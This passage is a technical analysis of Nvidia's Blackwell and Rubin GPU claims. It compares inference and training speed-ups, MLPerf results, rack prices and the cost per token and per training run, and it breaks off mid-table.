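Nvidia's claim of "up to 3.7x" over GB300 comes from its listed results on Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images as well as text. When each answer had to arrive within 1.5 seconds, Rubin handled 1,307 queries per second and GB300 handled 349. With a 12-second limit, Rubin's lead was 1.9x.

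### What Nvidia promised for Blackwell

Nvidia made similar claims when it announced Blackwell in March 2024. In its press release, Nvidia (2024) said that the GB200 rack would deliver up to 30x the inference performance of the same number of H100 GPUs, and cut cost and energy use by up to 25x. It also claimed training four times as fast.

The footnotes on Nvidia's GB200 page describe the inference test, which used an MoE model with 1.8 trillion parameters. Each request had 32,768 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens. The first token had to arrive within five seconds, and later tokens could be 50 milliseconds apart, or 20 per second per user. All the results were projections. Yole Group reported that Nvidia claimed only 7x on GPT-3, an older dense model with 175 billion parameters.

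A month later, Patel and Nishball (2024) used a simulator to find the source of the 30x gain in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*. Nvidia had run GB200 in a 4-bit format and Hopper in an 8-bit one, and without that difference the gain was about 18x. Nvidia had also split each layer of the model across 64 Hopper GPUs, although fast links connect only eight at a time. Patel and Nishball called this the worst possible arrangement. Together, the five-second limit and the long inputs also kept Hopper from using large batches. With 512 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, the simulated gain was below 8x.

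### What the tests found

In the first MLPerf results, from April 2025, a GB200 GPU was up to 3.4 times as fast as an H200 GPU on Llama 3.1 405B, far below the 30x Nvidia had claimed in 2024 for equal numbers of GPUs. Nvidia still advertised "up to 30x" for that round, but it was now comparing a whole rack with an eight-GPU server. The rack has nine times as many GPUs, and 3.4 times nine is about 30, so this result did not confirm the 2024 claim.

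The gains were larger on MoE models. In October 2025, Nvidia reported a 15x gain over the H200 on DeepSeek R1, based on SemiAnalysis's benchmark. It also claimed a 10x gain over the H200 on Kimi K2 Thinking, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs Supercharge MoE AI, Boosting Performance Up to 10X*. Nvidia based its tenfold projection for Rubin on the same model a few weeks later.

In February 2026, Patel and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1 on Blackwell systems and a well-tuned H100 baseline. At 116 tokens per second per user, GB200 produced up to 98 times as many tokens per GPU as the H100, and GB300 up to 100 times. When both used 8-bit formats, GB300 still produced 65 times as many. Patel, who had criticized the 30x claim in detail in 2024, wrote with colleagues that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had "under promised". Nvidia supplied the machines and helped tune them,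 but SemiAnalysis ran the tests and published the code.

That verdict is fair for the best case, but the 30x claim looks less secure at the speed Nvidia originally specified, 20 tokens per second per user. Patel and colleagues put Blackwell's gain in tokens per dollar at 65x at 116 tokens per second per user, almost six times Nvidia's speed, but only 9.7x at 40. A Blackwell GPU costs about 1.5 times as much per hour as an H100, so 9.7x per dollar is about 15x per GPU. At 20 tokens per second, the lead was probably smaller still. This doesn't disprove the 30x, because the tests used a smaller model than Nvidia's and probably shorter inputs, which may have helped the H100.

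The same is true of the 25x claims for cost and energy. The cost saving passes 25x somewhere between 40 and 116 tokens per second per user. A GB200 chip draws 1,200 W against the H100's 700 W, so a 98x gain per GPU is nearly 60x per watt, and a 15x gain per GPU is about 9x per watt.

### Fifty times per megawatt and a thirty-fifth of the cost

Nvidia used the February tests to make the new claim that GB300 delivers up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of Hopper and up to 35 times lower cost per token. In its announcement, Nvidia says the cost saving applies at low latency, meaning high speed per user, but doesn't specify the speed. On its performance hub, it quotes GB300's cost per token at 116 tokens per second per user, where Patel and colleagues measured the 100x. Both claims therefore probably apply at that speed, and nothing suggests they hold at 40 tokens per second per user.

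Smaller models also gain less. On a page presented as a fact-check of the 35x claim, Nvidia (2026) reports a 4x per-GPU advantage over Hopper for the eight-GPU B200 server on gpt-oss-120B, which has about a sixth as many parameters as DeepSeek R1.

### The fourfold training claim

The training claim is harder to check, because nobody appears to have repeated the comparison at Nvidia's scale of about 32,800 GPUs on each side. Huang made an equivalent claim on stage, that 2,000 Blackwell GPUs drawing 4 MW would do the work of 8,000 Hopper GPUs drawing 15 MW. GB200 has only about 2.5 times the H100's compute in the same format, so the rest of the fourfold gain per GPU had to come from faster links and better utilisation.

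In August 2025, 17 months after Nvidia announced GB200, Patel and Nishball (2025) reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that no one had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks. The copper connections inside the rack were unreliable, and the tools for finding faults were poor. Patel and Nishball calculated that GB200 cost 1.6 times as much per hour as the H100, so it had to be at least 1.6 times as fast to be worth buying for training.

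Customers have since reported gains of that order or better. In Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, Cohere reports training three times as fast on GB200, and Thinking Machines Lab reports twice the speed of the previous generation on GB300. Nvidia chose which customer figures to include, and they still fall short of fourfold.

Blackwell's record suggests that MoE models running at high speeds do reach Nvidia's largest inference multiples, sometimes years later, and that ordinary workloads get a fraction of them. The record is a weaker guide to whether Rubin will exceed Nvidia's claims for it, because Rubin does not repeat Blackwell's moves from groups of eight linked GPUs to 72 and from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic.

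### How far Rubin should still improve

Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin's lead to widen as its software matures, as Blackwell's did. Several of the chip's new features, including activation sparsity, had no tuned kernels in July. Other features save a little time at every step. For example, when a Blackwell GPU switches to a new expert, it has to rewrite a record of where that expert's weights are stored and wait before loading them. Rubin can include the address in the load instruction. Rubin also lets parts of a kernel start as soon as the parts of the previous kernel they depend on have finished, whereas on Blackwell they wait for the whole previous kernel.

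These savings matter most at high speeds, where fixed delays take up much of each step, as in the toy model.

But part of Blackwell's improvement after launch was recovery from a slow start after Hopper, which Rubin avoids because it can reuse Blackwell's kernels. CoreWeave's July test also already combined multi-token prediction, separate prefill and spreading experts widely, so operators can't count those gains again.

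The MLPerf figures suggest how much Rubin could still gain from software at low speeds. Its hardware is 2.3 to 2.4 times as fast as GB300's, but it leads by only 1.7x in the offline test. If Rubin's software became as efficient as GB300's, its throughput would rise by about 1.4x. If Rubin matched the 1.7x gain GB300 made in its first seven months, and GB300 did not improve, the lead would reach 2.8x, more than the hardware ratio supports without sparsity or 3-bit weights. In the server test Rubin already leads by 2x, so software has room to add only about 1.2x.

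GB300 will also get faster as its software improves. Nvidia reports software gains of up to 1.6x between the April and September rounds of MLPerf. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 changes to public serving software that developers made using AgentX as a guide, many of which should help both generations. Rubin's lead will widen only if its software improves faster than Blackwell's. That seems likely for fast services and long agent sessions, but for chat and batch work a buyer should not plan on a lead much larger than the hardware ratio.

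## Checking the claim of four times fewer GPUs for training

Nvidia's claim of "4x fewer GPUs" comes from a chart in Aubrey's technical post. According to the chart's projections, a lab would need 64,000 Blackwell GPUs (889 racks) or 16,000 Rubin GPUs (222 racks) to train an MoE model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in one month.

At the reported maximum ratings, a Rubin GPU draws 1.9 times the power of a GB200 GPU, so a cluster with a quarter as many GPUs would still need about half the power of the GB200 cluster. Each Rubin GPU also costs more per hour, so the cost would fall by less than three quarters.

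### Splitting the fourfold figure

Multiplying each GPU count by the dense NVFP4 peak of one GPU gives the peak compute of each cluster. An exaflop is 1,000 PF.

- 64,000 Blackwell GPUs × 10 PF = 640 exaflops
- 16,000 Rubin GPUs × 35 PF = 560 exaflops

Both clusters finish the same job in one month, although the Rubin cluster has an eighth less peak compute. Nvidia must therefore have assumed that Rubin's utilisation would be 640/560, or 1.14, times Blackwell's. The 4x is the product of 3.5x from peak compute per GPU and 1.14x from utilisation. Aubrey writes "approximately one-quarter", so some of the 1.14x may be rounding.

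This split assumes that both clusters train in NVFP4. Aubrey doesn't name a format for the scenario, and the required utilisation changes a lot with the format and the Blackwell rack:

| Blackwell baseline | Rubin trains in | Gain in peak compute per GPU | Utilisation gain needed for 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 in NVFP4 | NVFP4 | 3.5x | 1.14x |
| GB200 in 8-bit | 8-bit | 3.5x | 1.14x |
| GB200 in 8-bit | NVFP4 | 7x | 0.57x |
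| GB300 in NVFP4 | NVFP4 | 2.3x | 1.7x |

If the Blackwell baseline trains in 8 bits and Rubin in 4, the claim is easy to meet, because Rubin needs little more than half of Blackwell's utilisation. But switching from 8 bits to 4 would also double a GB200's peak throughput and triple a GB300's. To meet the claim against a GB300 that already trains in NVFP4, Rubin would need 1.7 times the GB300's utilisation, which would be hard for a new system to reach.

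### How many parameters are active

The arithmetic in training an MoE model depends on its active parameters, meaning those it uses for each token. Nvidia didn't give their number, but a standard rule of thumb allows an estimate. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the corrections:

*total operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens*

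At 30% utilisation over a 30-day month, the Rubin cluster would perform 560 exaflops × 0.3 × 2.59 million seconds, or about 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Dividing by six and by 100 trillion tokens gives about 0.7 trillion active parameters. The Blackwell cluster would need 26% utilisation to complete the same training in a month.

That is 7% of the model's parameters, a plausible share. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on its largest open model, lists the active parameters of several recent MoE models. Kimi-K2.6 uses 32 billion of 1 trillion (3%), GLM-5.1 40 billion of 754 billion (5%), and Nemotron 3 Ultra 55 billion of 550 billion (10%). To finish in a month, Rubin would need 13% utilisation if the 10-trillion-parameter model were as sparse as Kimi, and 41% if it were as sparse as Nemotron.

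The 30% is an assumption and may be too high for NVFP4. In June, Nvidia reported that a GB300 GPU sustained 1.65 PF while training DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter MoE model. That is 33% of the GPU's 8-bit peak but 11% of its NVFP4 peak. A Rubin GPU at 30% of its NVFP4 peak would sustain 10.5 PF, more than six times as much. At the measured GB300 rate, 64,000 GPUs could train a model with about 0.46 trillion active parameters in the month, so Nvidia may have assumed a sparser model.

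### What slows down the training of an MoE model

Training a 10-trillion-parameter model takes more than one rack of either generation. Training needs far more memory per parameter than serving because the GPUs also store the values used to update each parameter. The setup in *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a report on a small language model trained partly in NVFP4, is typical. It keeps each parameter in 16 bits, plus a more precise copy, two running averages and the latest correction in 32 bits each. That is 18 bytes per parameter, or 180 TB for 10 trillion. One copy of the model would fill the memory of about 625 Rubin GPUs (nine racks) or 950 GB200 GPUs (more than 13 racks), before counting any intermediate results.

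The operator can give each rack a few of the model's layers and pass the text from rack to rack. All the experts in a layer can then sit in the same rack. This only works well if every rack takes equally long, since the slowest holds up the others. Nvidia says imbalances between racks become more pronounced as the arithmetic gets faster. On DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia reduced the imbalances to less than 1% by dividing up the layers more carefully, which cut training time by 4%.

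Within a rack, the main obstacle is the exchange of tokens between experts. Suppose that a GB200 GPU takes 10 ms to do the arithmetic for one layer and 4 ms to exchange the tokens. If the software works on one batch of text while it sends another, the exchange adds no time. Rubin does the same arithmetic in 2.9 ms at best, but with Blackwell's links the exchange would still take 4 ms, and the GPU would have to wait for it. The exchange takes 2 ms at the doubled bandwidth Nvidia announced in January and 2.4 ms at the current specification, so in both cases it finishes before the arithmetic does.

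Faster links therefore let Rubin use its extra compute, but they don't obviously explain a higher utilisation than Blackwell's. Nvidia says its GB300 runs already hid nearly all of the expert traffic behind computation, and speeding up hidden traffic saves no time. The Rubin cluster also has less total link bandwidth. Its 16,000 GPUs at 3 TB/s have 48,000 TB/s, against 115,000 TB/s for 64,000 Blackwell GPUs, and the Rubin GPUs have to exchange just as many tokens.

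Memory may explain some of the gain. When a GPU runs short of memory, the software discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, which adds work without advancing the training. Nvidia says GB300 trains faster than GB200 partly because it recalculates less, and Rubin has the same 288 GB per GPU as GB300. But the scenario uses far fewer Rubin GPUs, so the Rubin cluster has only 38% of the Blackwell cluster's total memory.

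The most likely source of the 1.14x is the size of the cluster. The GPUs have to synchronise at every step, so they all wait for the slowest one, and a cluster with four times as many GPUs is more likely to contain a slow or broken one. In CoreWeave's June results, GB300 systems finished the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs, 3.09 minutes on 4,096 and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. Training was 2.7 times faster with four times the GPUs, an efficiency of 69%. A month-long run should lose less efficiency than this because each GPU has more work per step. If Blackwell lost only 12.5% of its efficiency going from 16,000 to 64,000 GPUs, that would account for the whole 1.14x.

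### How far labs can train in NVFP4

Four-bit numbers are riskier in training than in serving. Serving requires rounding a finished model's parameters only once, whereas training adds up millions of small corrections, so a consistent rounding error can accumulate. One remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. If the format can store 0 and 0.5 but nothing between them, the GPU rounds 0.3 up 60% of the time and down 40% of the time, so the results average 0.3.

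In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia first showed that 4-bit training could work over a long run. It trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, and the model's error closely followed that of an 8-bit version, with a small gap appearing late in training.

Nemotron 3 Ultra was a much larger test. Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens, in what it believed was the largest stable NVFP4 run to date. To measure how the format affected error, the team took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued training them in 16 bits for another 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's error was less than 0.4% higher on average than that of the 16-bit copies. The run did become unstable at one point, but switching to 16 bits didn't fix this, so NVFP4 probably wasn't the cause.

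Nvidia's scenario, with 0.7 trillion active parameters and 100 trillion tokens, would take about 66 times as much arithmetic as Nemotron 3 Ultra. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution about such a jump. It compares several NVFP4 methods on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. With every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. A lab therefore can't rely on a short trial to find out whether its method will work in a long run. Several of the researchers work at Nvidia, which makes their judgement that there is "still no definitive solution" more persuasive.

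Nvidia is no longer alone in attempting 4-bit training. In June, AMD (2026) announced its own MLPerf training entries in a related 4-bit format. NVFP4 is established for training models of up to about half a trillion parameters, with a small loss of accuracy, but a lab planning a run at the scale in Nvidia's claim would be taking a technical risk.

Keeping parts of the network in higher precision also slows training. Agrusa and colleagues had to leave the last 15% of the network in 16 bits to keep training stable. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the last 16 layers stayed in higher precision, along with the attention projections and several other parts. Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell at 16 bits, and 16-bit work takes a disproportionate share of the time because it is slow on both chips.

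Suppose 15% of the arithmetic is in 16 bits and the rest in NVFP4. The time for each unit of work, at peak speed, is:

- GB200: 0.85/10 + 0.15/2.5 = 0.145
- Rubin: 0.85/35 + 0.15/4 = 0.062

Rubin's advantage falls from 3.5x to 2.3x. To reach 4x, its utilisation would have to be 1.7 times Blackwell's, rather than 1.14 times. If the lab could run the sensitive layers in 8 bits, the advantage would return to 3.5x, because Rubin's 8-bit gain is as large as its 4-bit gain.

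Even where training uses NVFP4, the speedup over 16-bit training may be smaller than the peak figures suggest. Switching to NVFP4 sped up the training of Dory1.0-4B by only about 20%, although Blackwell's 4-bit peak is at least four times its 16-bit peak. Only about a fifth of the original running time can have received the full speedup. Dory is a small model, and larger ones may gain more because they spend more of their time on the big multiplications that NVFP4 speeds up. Dory was trained in NVFP4 for the first 4.5 trillion tokens and in 16 bits after that.

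### What MLPerf Training v6.1 measured

The first public training results for Vera Rubin came out on 16 November 2026, in MLPerf Training 6.1. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* page describes the suite as a measure of how fast systems train models to a target quality. A system that calculates faster but less accurately may need more steps to reach that target and save no time. This makes the test harder to game with low-precision number formats than a count of tokens per second would be.

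Nvidia (2026) compared its Rubin entries with GB300 entries that it calls highly optimized:

| Test | Type of job | GPUs | Rubin's gain per GPU over GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Pretraining, MoE | 1,024 | 2x |
| gpt-oss 20B | Pretraining, MoE | 64 | 1.6x |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pretraining, dense | 72 | 1.6x |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | Fine-tuning, dense | 72 | 1.5x |
| FLUX.1 | Image generation | 72 | 1.5x |
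| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | Reinforcement learning, MoE | 64 | 1.4x |
| DLRMv4 | Recommendations | 128 | 1.4x |

The DeepSeek-V3 test is the closest to Nvidia's scenario. Rubin finished in 4.14 minutes and GB300 in 8.03, so Rubin was 1.94 times as fast. That is below the 2.3x ratio of their peak NVFP4 speeds and well below the 3.5x ratio of their peak 8-bit speeds. If both systems used the same low-precision format, Rubin's utilisation was lower than GB300's. In Nvidia's projection, utilisation rises from one generation to the next.

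The other six gains are near the low end of the 1.5x to 2x range that Li guessed in January for software not written for the chip, even though Nvidia had a strong incentive to tune these entries. They are also close to the 1.6x gain in 16-bit compute, so some of the work in these tests may still run in 16 bits. The gains could also be limited because it is harder to keep a fast chip busy when training small models on 64 or 72 GPUs.

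The 1.4x result for reinforcement learning is the most awkward one for Nvidia. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program grades them, and the GPUs adjust the parameters to make good answers more likely. Much of the work is therefore decode, the generation of text token by token, where Rubin's memory bandwidth should give it an advantage of up to 2.4x. Nvidia's fourfold claim doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which labs now use heavily to build reasoning models and agents, so a lab that plans its whole training budget around the claim would overestimate the saving.

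Rubin scaled well within the range Nvidia tested. Going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs on DeepSeek-V3 cut the training time from 16 minutes to about four, a scaling efficiency of about 97%, according to Koparkar. The round's largest runs all used Blackwell. Nvidia trained DeepSeek-V3 on 10,240 GB300 GPUs, and Microsoft Azure used the same number of GB200 GPUs. Nvidia's GB300 cluster set the fastest time on DeepSeek-V3, the only one of the seven tests in which Rubin did not come first.

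### From GB300 back to the claim's baseline

Nvidia's scenario compares Rubin with the older Blackwell, so the MLPerf gains understate how close Rubin comes to the claim. In the June round, Nvidia found that GB300 trained up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 on the same number of GPUs. It attributes the speedup to higher NVFP4 compute, larger memory and a higher power limit that lets the GPU sustain its peak performance.

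The 1.6x is a best case. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026) lists times for Llama 3.1 8B on 64 GPUs: 12.4 minutes for GB300 and 16.5 for GB200, a gain of 1.33x. Multiplying the two steps gives a rough estimate of Rubin's gain over GB200:

- Llama 3.1 8B: 1.6 × 1.33 = 2.1x
- DeepSeek-V3, using the smaller GB300 gain: 1.94 × 1.33 = 2.6x
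- DeepSeek-V3, using the larger GB300 gain: 1.94 × 1.6 = 3.1x

The DeepSeek-V3 estimates use a GB300 gain that may come from a different model, and they combine results from June and November. If software changed the gap between the two Blackwell racks in those five months, the true figure would be different. Even the most favourable combination is below 4x.

### What might change at 16,000 GPUs

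These estimates compare equal numbers of GPUs, while Nvidia compares clusters that finish training in the same time. Nvidia's method favors Rubin. If Blackwell does lose 12.5% of its efficiency when a cluster grows from 16,000 to 64,000 GPUs, a 3.1x gain at equal size means Rubin needs about 3.5x fewer GPUs.

Model size may help too. Rubin's largest gain in MLPerf was on the largest model, and a 10-trillion-parameter model is about 15 times as big as DeepSeek-V3. It would put more strain on memory and links, the areas where GB200 is weakest. (The reinforcement learning test also used a large model and gained only 1.4x, so size is not enough by itself.)

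Nvidia made GB300 train DeepSeek-V3 1.3x faster in three months through software alone, by merging kernels, taking the CPU out of the training loop and overlapping more of the traffic between GPUs with computation. An equal improvement on Rubin would raise the 3.1x to 4x if GB200's speed stayed the same. According to an AI-generated summary above Nvidia's November post, reruns with newer software have already shortened Rubin's times on three of the smaller tests, though MLCommons has not verified the rerun results.

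It is harder to predict how a new rack will behave over a month. Rubin's DeepSeek-V3 run used a sixteenth of the GPUs in Nvidia's scenario and lasted four minutes. At the training speed Nvidia reported for GB300 in June, the eight-minute GB300 run would have processed about 3 billion tokens, roughly one thirty-thousandth of the 100 trillion in the scenario. Such short runs provide little evidence about failures, which are a concern because GB200 had a slow, fault-prone start as a training system. Aubrey says that Rubin racks can reroute traffic around faults and keep running while technicians replace parts. That would raise utilisation if it works at scale, but no public Rubin run has tested it with close to 16,000 GPUs.

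For now, a lab replacing 64,000 GB200 GPUs should plan on 18,000 to 25,000 Rubin GPUs rather than 16,000. The lower number assumes the 3.5x gain, and the higher number assumes the 2.6x gain. A lab choosing between Rubin and GB300 for pretraining a large MoE model can expect to need about half as many GPUs with Rubin.

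## Converting the multiples into dollars per token and per training run

Needing half as many GPUs doesn't halve the cost, because an hour of a Rubin GPU costs more than an hour of a Blackwell GPU. The same is true of serving, where

*cost per token = cost per GPU-hour / tokens per GPU-hour*

SemiAnalysis lists a GB200 GPU running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 3,017 tokens per second when each user gets 200 tokens per second. That is 10.9 million tokens an hour, so at $1.86 per GPU-hour, a million tokens cost $0.17. At 150 tokens per second per user, the same GPU handles 18,646 tokens per second and the cost falls to $0.03 per million.

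A new chip saves money only if its speed-up is larger than the ratio of its cost per GPU-hour to the old chip's. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, a GB300 GPU produces up to 2.83 times as many tokens as a GB200 GPU and costs 20% more per hour. Dividing 2.83 by 1.2 gives 2.36, close to the 2.31x gain per dollar that SemiAnalysis reports.

### Ownership costs and the break-even speed-up

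In July 2026, Ibarra and colleagues estimated the ownership cost per GPU-hour at $3.57 for Rubin, $1.84 for GB200 and $2.36 for GB300. Rubin's break-even speed-ups are therefore:

- against GB200: 3.57 / 1.84 = 1.94x
- against GB300: 3.57 / 2.36 = 1.51x

These costs cover the hardware, the data center and electricity for an operator that owns its racks. They assume the same cooling overhead for both generations. Rubin can use coolant at 45°C, so a data center designed for it could run without chillers, and its true cost there may be a little lower.

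Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), an investment newsletter's analysis of recent purchase orders, provides a check on the GB300 figure. It puts the rack at just under $5.0 million, or $5.68 million installed, and spreads the installed cost over five years. Space and power add about $318,000 a year. If all 72 GPUs run every hour of the year, the total is $2.31 per GPU-hour. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T* also gives $2.31 for GB300, in a slightly newer price list that has $1.86 for GB200 and no price for Rubin.

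GPUs don't work every hour, and the cost of an idle hour falls on the busy ones. Data Gravity calculates $2.56 per useful GPU-hour if the rack is busy 90% of the time and $3.84 if it is busy 60% of the time. (The share of busy hours is a different measure from utilisation.)

### How rack prices move the break-even

Published rack prices vary widely. Tom's Hardware reports estimates by the bank Morgan Stanley of about $4 million for GB300 and $7.8 million for Rubin. In another article, a source told Tom's Hardware that GB300 costs $6 million to $6.5 million and Rubin only $5 million to $7 million, though the headline goes up to $8.8 million. The highest estimate is from the broker Bernstein, which put a Rubin rack at $9.1 million in June, as 卜 reports in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*

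The table converts these prices into hourly costs using Data Gravity's method. It assumes that installation costs about $0.7 million for each rack and that space and power cost $196 per kilowatt per month. It uses Bernstein's figure of 220 kW for a Rubin rack and about 135 kW for a GB300 rack. Where a source gives a range, the table uses the midpoint.

| Source of rack prices | GB300 rack | Rubin rack | GB300 per GPU-hour | Rubin per GPU-hour | Break-even |
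|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Gravity for GB300, Morgan Stanley for Rubin | $5.0M | $7.8M | $2.31 | $3.51 | 1.5x |
| Data Gravity for GB300, Bernstein for Rubin | $5.0M | $9.1M | $2.31 | $3.92 | 1.7x |
| Morgan Stanley for both | $4.0M | $7.8M | $1.99 | $3.51 | 1.8x |
| Tom's Hardware's source for both | $6.25M | $6.0M | $2.70 | $2.94 | 1.1x |

The first row is very close to SemiAnalysis's 1.51x, but it compares a small buyer's price for GB300 with a large cloud company's price for Rubin. The third row compares the same kind of buyer on both sides, so a large cloud company should also test its plans against 1.8x. The last row looks too favourable to Rubin. The source warned that many quotes exclude a proper warranty. A Rubin rack price of $8.8 million would raise the break-even to 1.4x.

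Memory prices explain part of the spread. Bernstein expects HBM4 to rise from $16.60 per gigabyte to about $53 by 2027, when Rubin ships in volume. A Rubin rack has about 20,700 GB of HBM4, so this increase alone would add about $750,000 per rack.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that some of Nvidia's biggest customers had been told to expect price increases, in many cases of more than 15%, on both Rubin and Blackwell servers shipped from early 2027. An equal increase on both would leave the break-even almost unchanged, but the increase depends on the chip generation and the amount of memory, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Eyes More Than 15% Price Hikes for Vera Rubin* (2026). For a buyer choosing between a GB300 rack at today's price and a Rubin rack next year at 15% above its current price, the break-even is about 1.7x.

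Electricity prices matter much less. For a one-gigawatt Rubin data center paying a fairly high $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, Bernstein estimates $1.3 billion a year for electricity and $7.9 billion for depreciation.

The number of years over which the operator spreads the purchase matters more if it differs between the racks. GB300 is the older design and may lose its value sooner. If it is worth running for four years and Rubin for five, the first row's break-even falls from 1.5x to 1.3x.

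### What renters pay

A renter's break-even depends on how much of Rubin's gain the cloud company keeps. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, May 2026) estimated a floor and a ceiling for Rubin rents. The floor is $4.92 per GPU-hour on a five-year contract, which would earn a cloud company the same 15.6% annual return as a typical GB300 project. The ceiling is $12.25, at which a renter would pay as much per unit of 8-bit compute as on GB300.

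Nishball and colleagues put GB300 rent at $0.70 per petaflop, or about $3.50 per GPU-hour. To break even, a Rubin renter needs a speed-up over the GB300 of 1.4x at the floor price and 3.5x at the ceiling price. At $8.00 per GPU-hour, which they consider possible, the renter needs 2.3x and the cloud company earns 38% a year.

List prices are a poor guide to what large customers pay. CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* lists four GB200 GPUs at $42 an hour, or $10.50 each, and offers GB300 prices only on request. According to Data Gravity, long-term contracts cost far less than $10.50 per GPU-hour.

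The most a renter should pay for Rubin is their current rent times the speed-up on their own job. At a rent of $3.50 for GB300, that limit is about $9.80 for chat, using the 2.8x speed-up estimated from CoreWeave's July test. It is $6.80 for pretraining a large MoE model and about $5.90 for offline batch work, where Rubin led the best GB300 result by 1.7x in MLPerf.

### Cost per token at each speed

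Ibarra and colleagues divided their hourly costs by the throughput measured on DeepSeek R1 to get the cost per token. The first three rows of the table give Rubin's cost advantage over Blackwell racks running July 2026 software. The speed-ups in those rows are the cost ratios multiplied by the price ratio.

The last two rows use the MLPerf results for DeepSeek R1, compared with GB300's best entries of 2026.

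| Workload | Baseline | Speed-up per GPU | Times cheaper | Fall in cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens/s per user | GB200 | 2.9x | 1.5 | 33% |
| 200 to 250 tokens/s per user | GB200 | 5.8x | 3 | 67% |
| 300 tokens/s per user | GB300 | 7.6x | 5 | 80% |
| MLPerf offline | GB300 | 1.7x | 1.1 | 10% |
| MLPerf server | GB300 | 2.0x | 1.3 | 25% |

Rubin nearly breaks even with GB300 on offline work. At Morgan Stanley's rack prices, the break-even multiple is 1.8x, and a Rubin token would cost about 5% more than a GB300 token. An operator that runs mostly overnight jobs has little reason to pay for Rubin until its software improves.

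Rubin's savings are large at high speeds, but its tokens are still expensive. At 300 tokens per second per user, Ibarra and colleagues' figures imply a cost of about $3.10 per million output tokens on Rubin, compared with around $15 on GB300.

At up to 100 tokens per second, Rubin's 2.8x throughput per GPU over GB300 makes its tokens about 1.85x cheaper, a larger saving than the 1.5x against GB200. If both figures are right, tokens at these speeds cost less on GB200 than on the newer GB300, because GB300's extra throughput doesn't cover its higher price. The newest Blackwell is therefore not always the right baseline.

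None of the ratios in the table is close to ten. A tenfold cut in cost against GB200 would require a per-GPU speed-up of about 19x (10 × 1.94). Even CoreWeave's headline result against GB200's 2025 software, a cost reduction of nearly 8x, corresponds to a per-GPU speed-up of only about 15x.

Nvidia wrote that Rubin's tenfold throughput per megawatt translates into one-tenth the token cost, and later repeated both figures with GB200 as the baseline. The two claims would be equivalent if a megawatt of Rubin GPUs cost the same per hour as a megawatt of GB200 GPUs, but SemiAnalysis's ratios imply that a megawatt of Rubin GPUs costs 20% to 25% more.

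### Why Nvidia's cost ratio is larger than its power ratio

Nvidia's August claims for Rubin over GB300, 30x per megawatt and 35x in cost, are inconsistent with SemiAnalysis's results and with Nvidia's other comparisons. When Nvidia compared GB300 with Hopper, the gain per megawatt was larger than the gain in cost. Converge Digest reported the gains as 50x per megawatt and 35x in cost, and Nvidia's technical post on AgentX gave 15x and 10x.

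The two ratios are linked:

*cost gain = gain per megawatt × power ratio / price ratio*

The power ratio is the new GPU's power divided by the old one's. SemiAnalysis's ratios are about 1.4 for power and 1.51 for price, so a 30x gain per megawatt is only a 28x reduction in cost. For the same gain to reduce cost 35x, the power ratio would have to be a sixth higher than the price ratio.

Nvidia measures throughput per provisioned megawatt, so it may have used a higher power ratio. The chips' maximum ratings, 2,300 W for Rubin and 1,400 W for Blackwell, give a ratio of 1.64 and a cost gain of 33x. Data Gravity expects Rubin racks to approach 250 kW, against up to 140 kW for GB300, and that ratio of 1.8 gives the full 35x. The match may be a coincidence, since Nvidia doesn't explain in its posts how it calculated the cost.

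Nvidia could also have assumed a lower price for Rubin. With SemiAnalysis's power ratio, a Rubin GPU would have to cost only 1.2 times as much per hour as a GB300 GPU to reach 35x, which is lower than most of the estimates above.

The other possibility is that the 35x and the 30x come from different operating points. As long as each GPU's power and hourly cost are fixed, the gains per megawatt and per dollar are largest at the same speed. Nvidia gives no speed for the 35x. If it comes from a slightly higher speed than the 30x, closer to GB300's limit, the gain per megawatt at that speed must also have been more than 30x. A buyer should ask Nvidia for the speed and both hourly costs before using the 35x.

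### The price of a training run

At SemiAnalysis's ownership costs, the month of training (720 hours) in Nvidia's scenario would cost:

- Blackwell: 64,000 × 720 × $1.84 = $85 million
- Rubin: 16,000 × 720 × $3.57 = $41 million

Using a quarter of the GPUs therefore cuts the cost by about half. If the job needs 18,000 to 25,000 Rubin GPUs, as the MLPerf results suggest, it would cost $46 million to $64 million, or 24% to 45% less than on Blackwell.

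A lab that rents GPUs would pay more. The 16,000-GPU run would cost $57 million at the lowest rental price that Nishball and colleagues estimated and $141 million at the highest, so most of the saving could go to the cloud company.

The saving is smaller against GB300. The last column uses the price ratio of about 1.8 from Morgan Stanley's rack prices.

| MLPerf training result | Speed-up per GPU over GB300 | Change in cost, price ratio 1.51 | Change in cost, price ratio 1.8 |
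|---|---|---|---|
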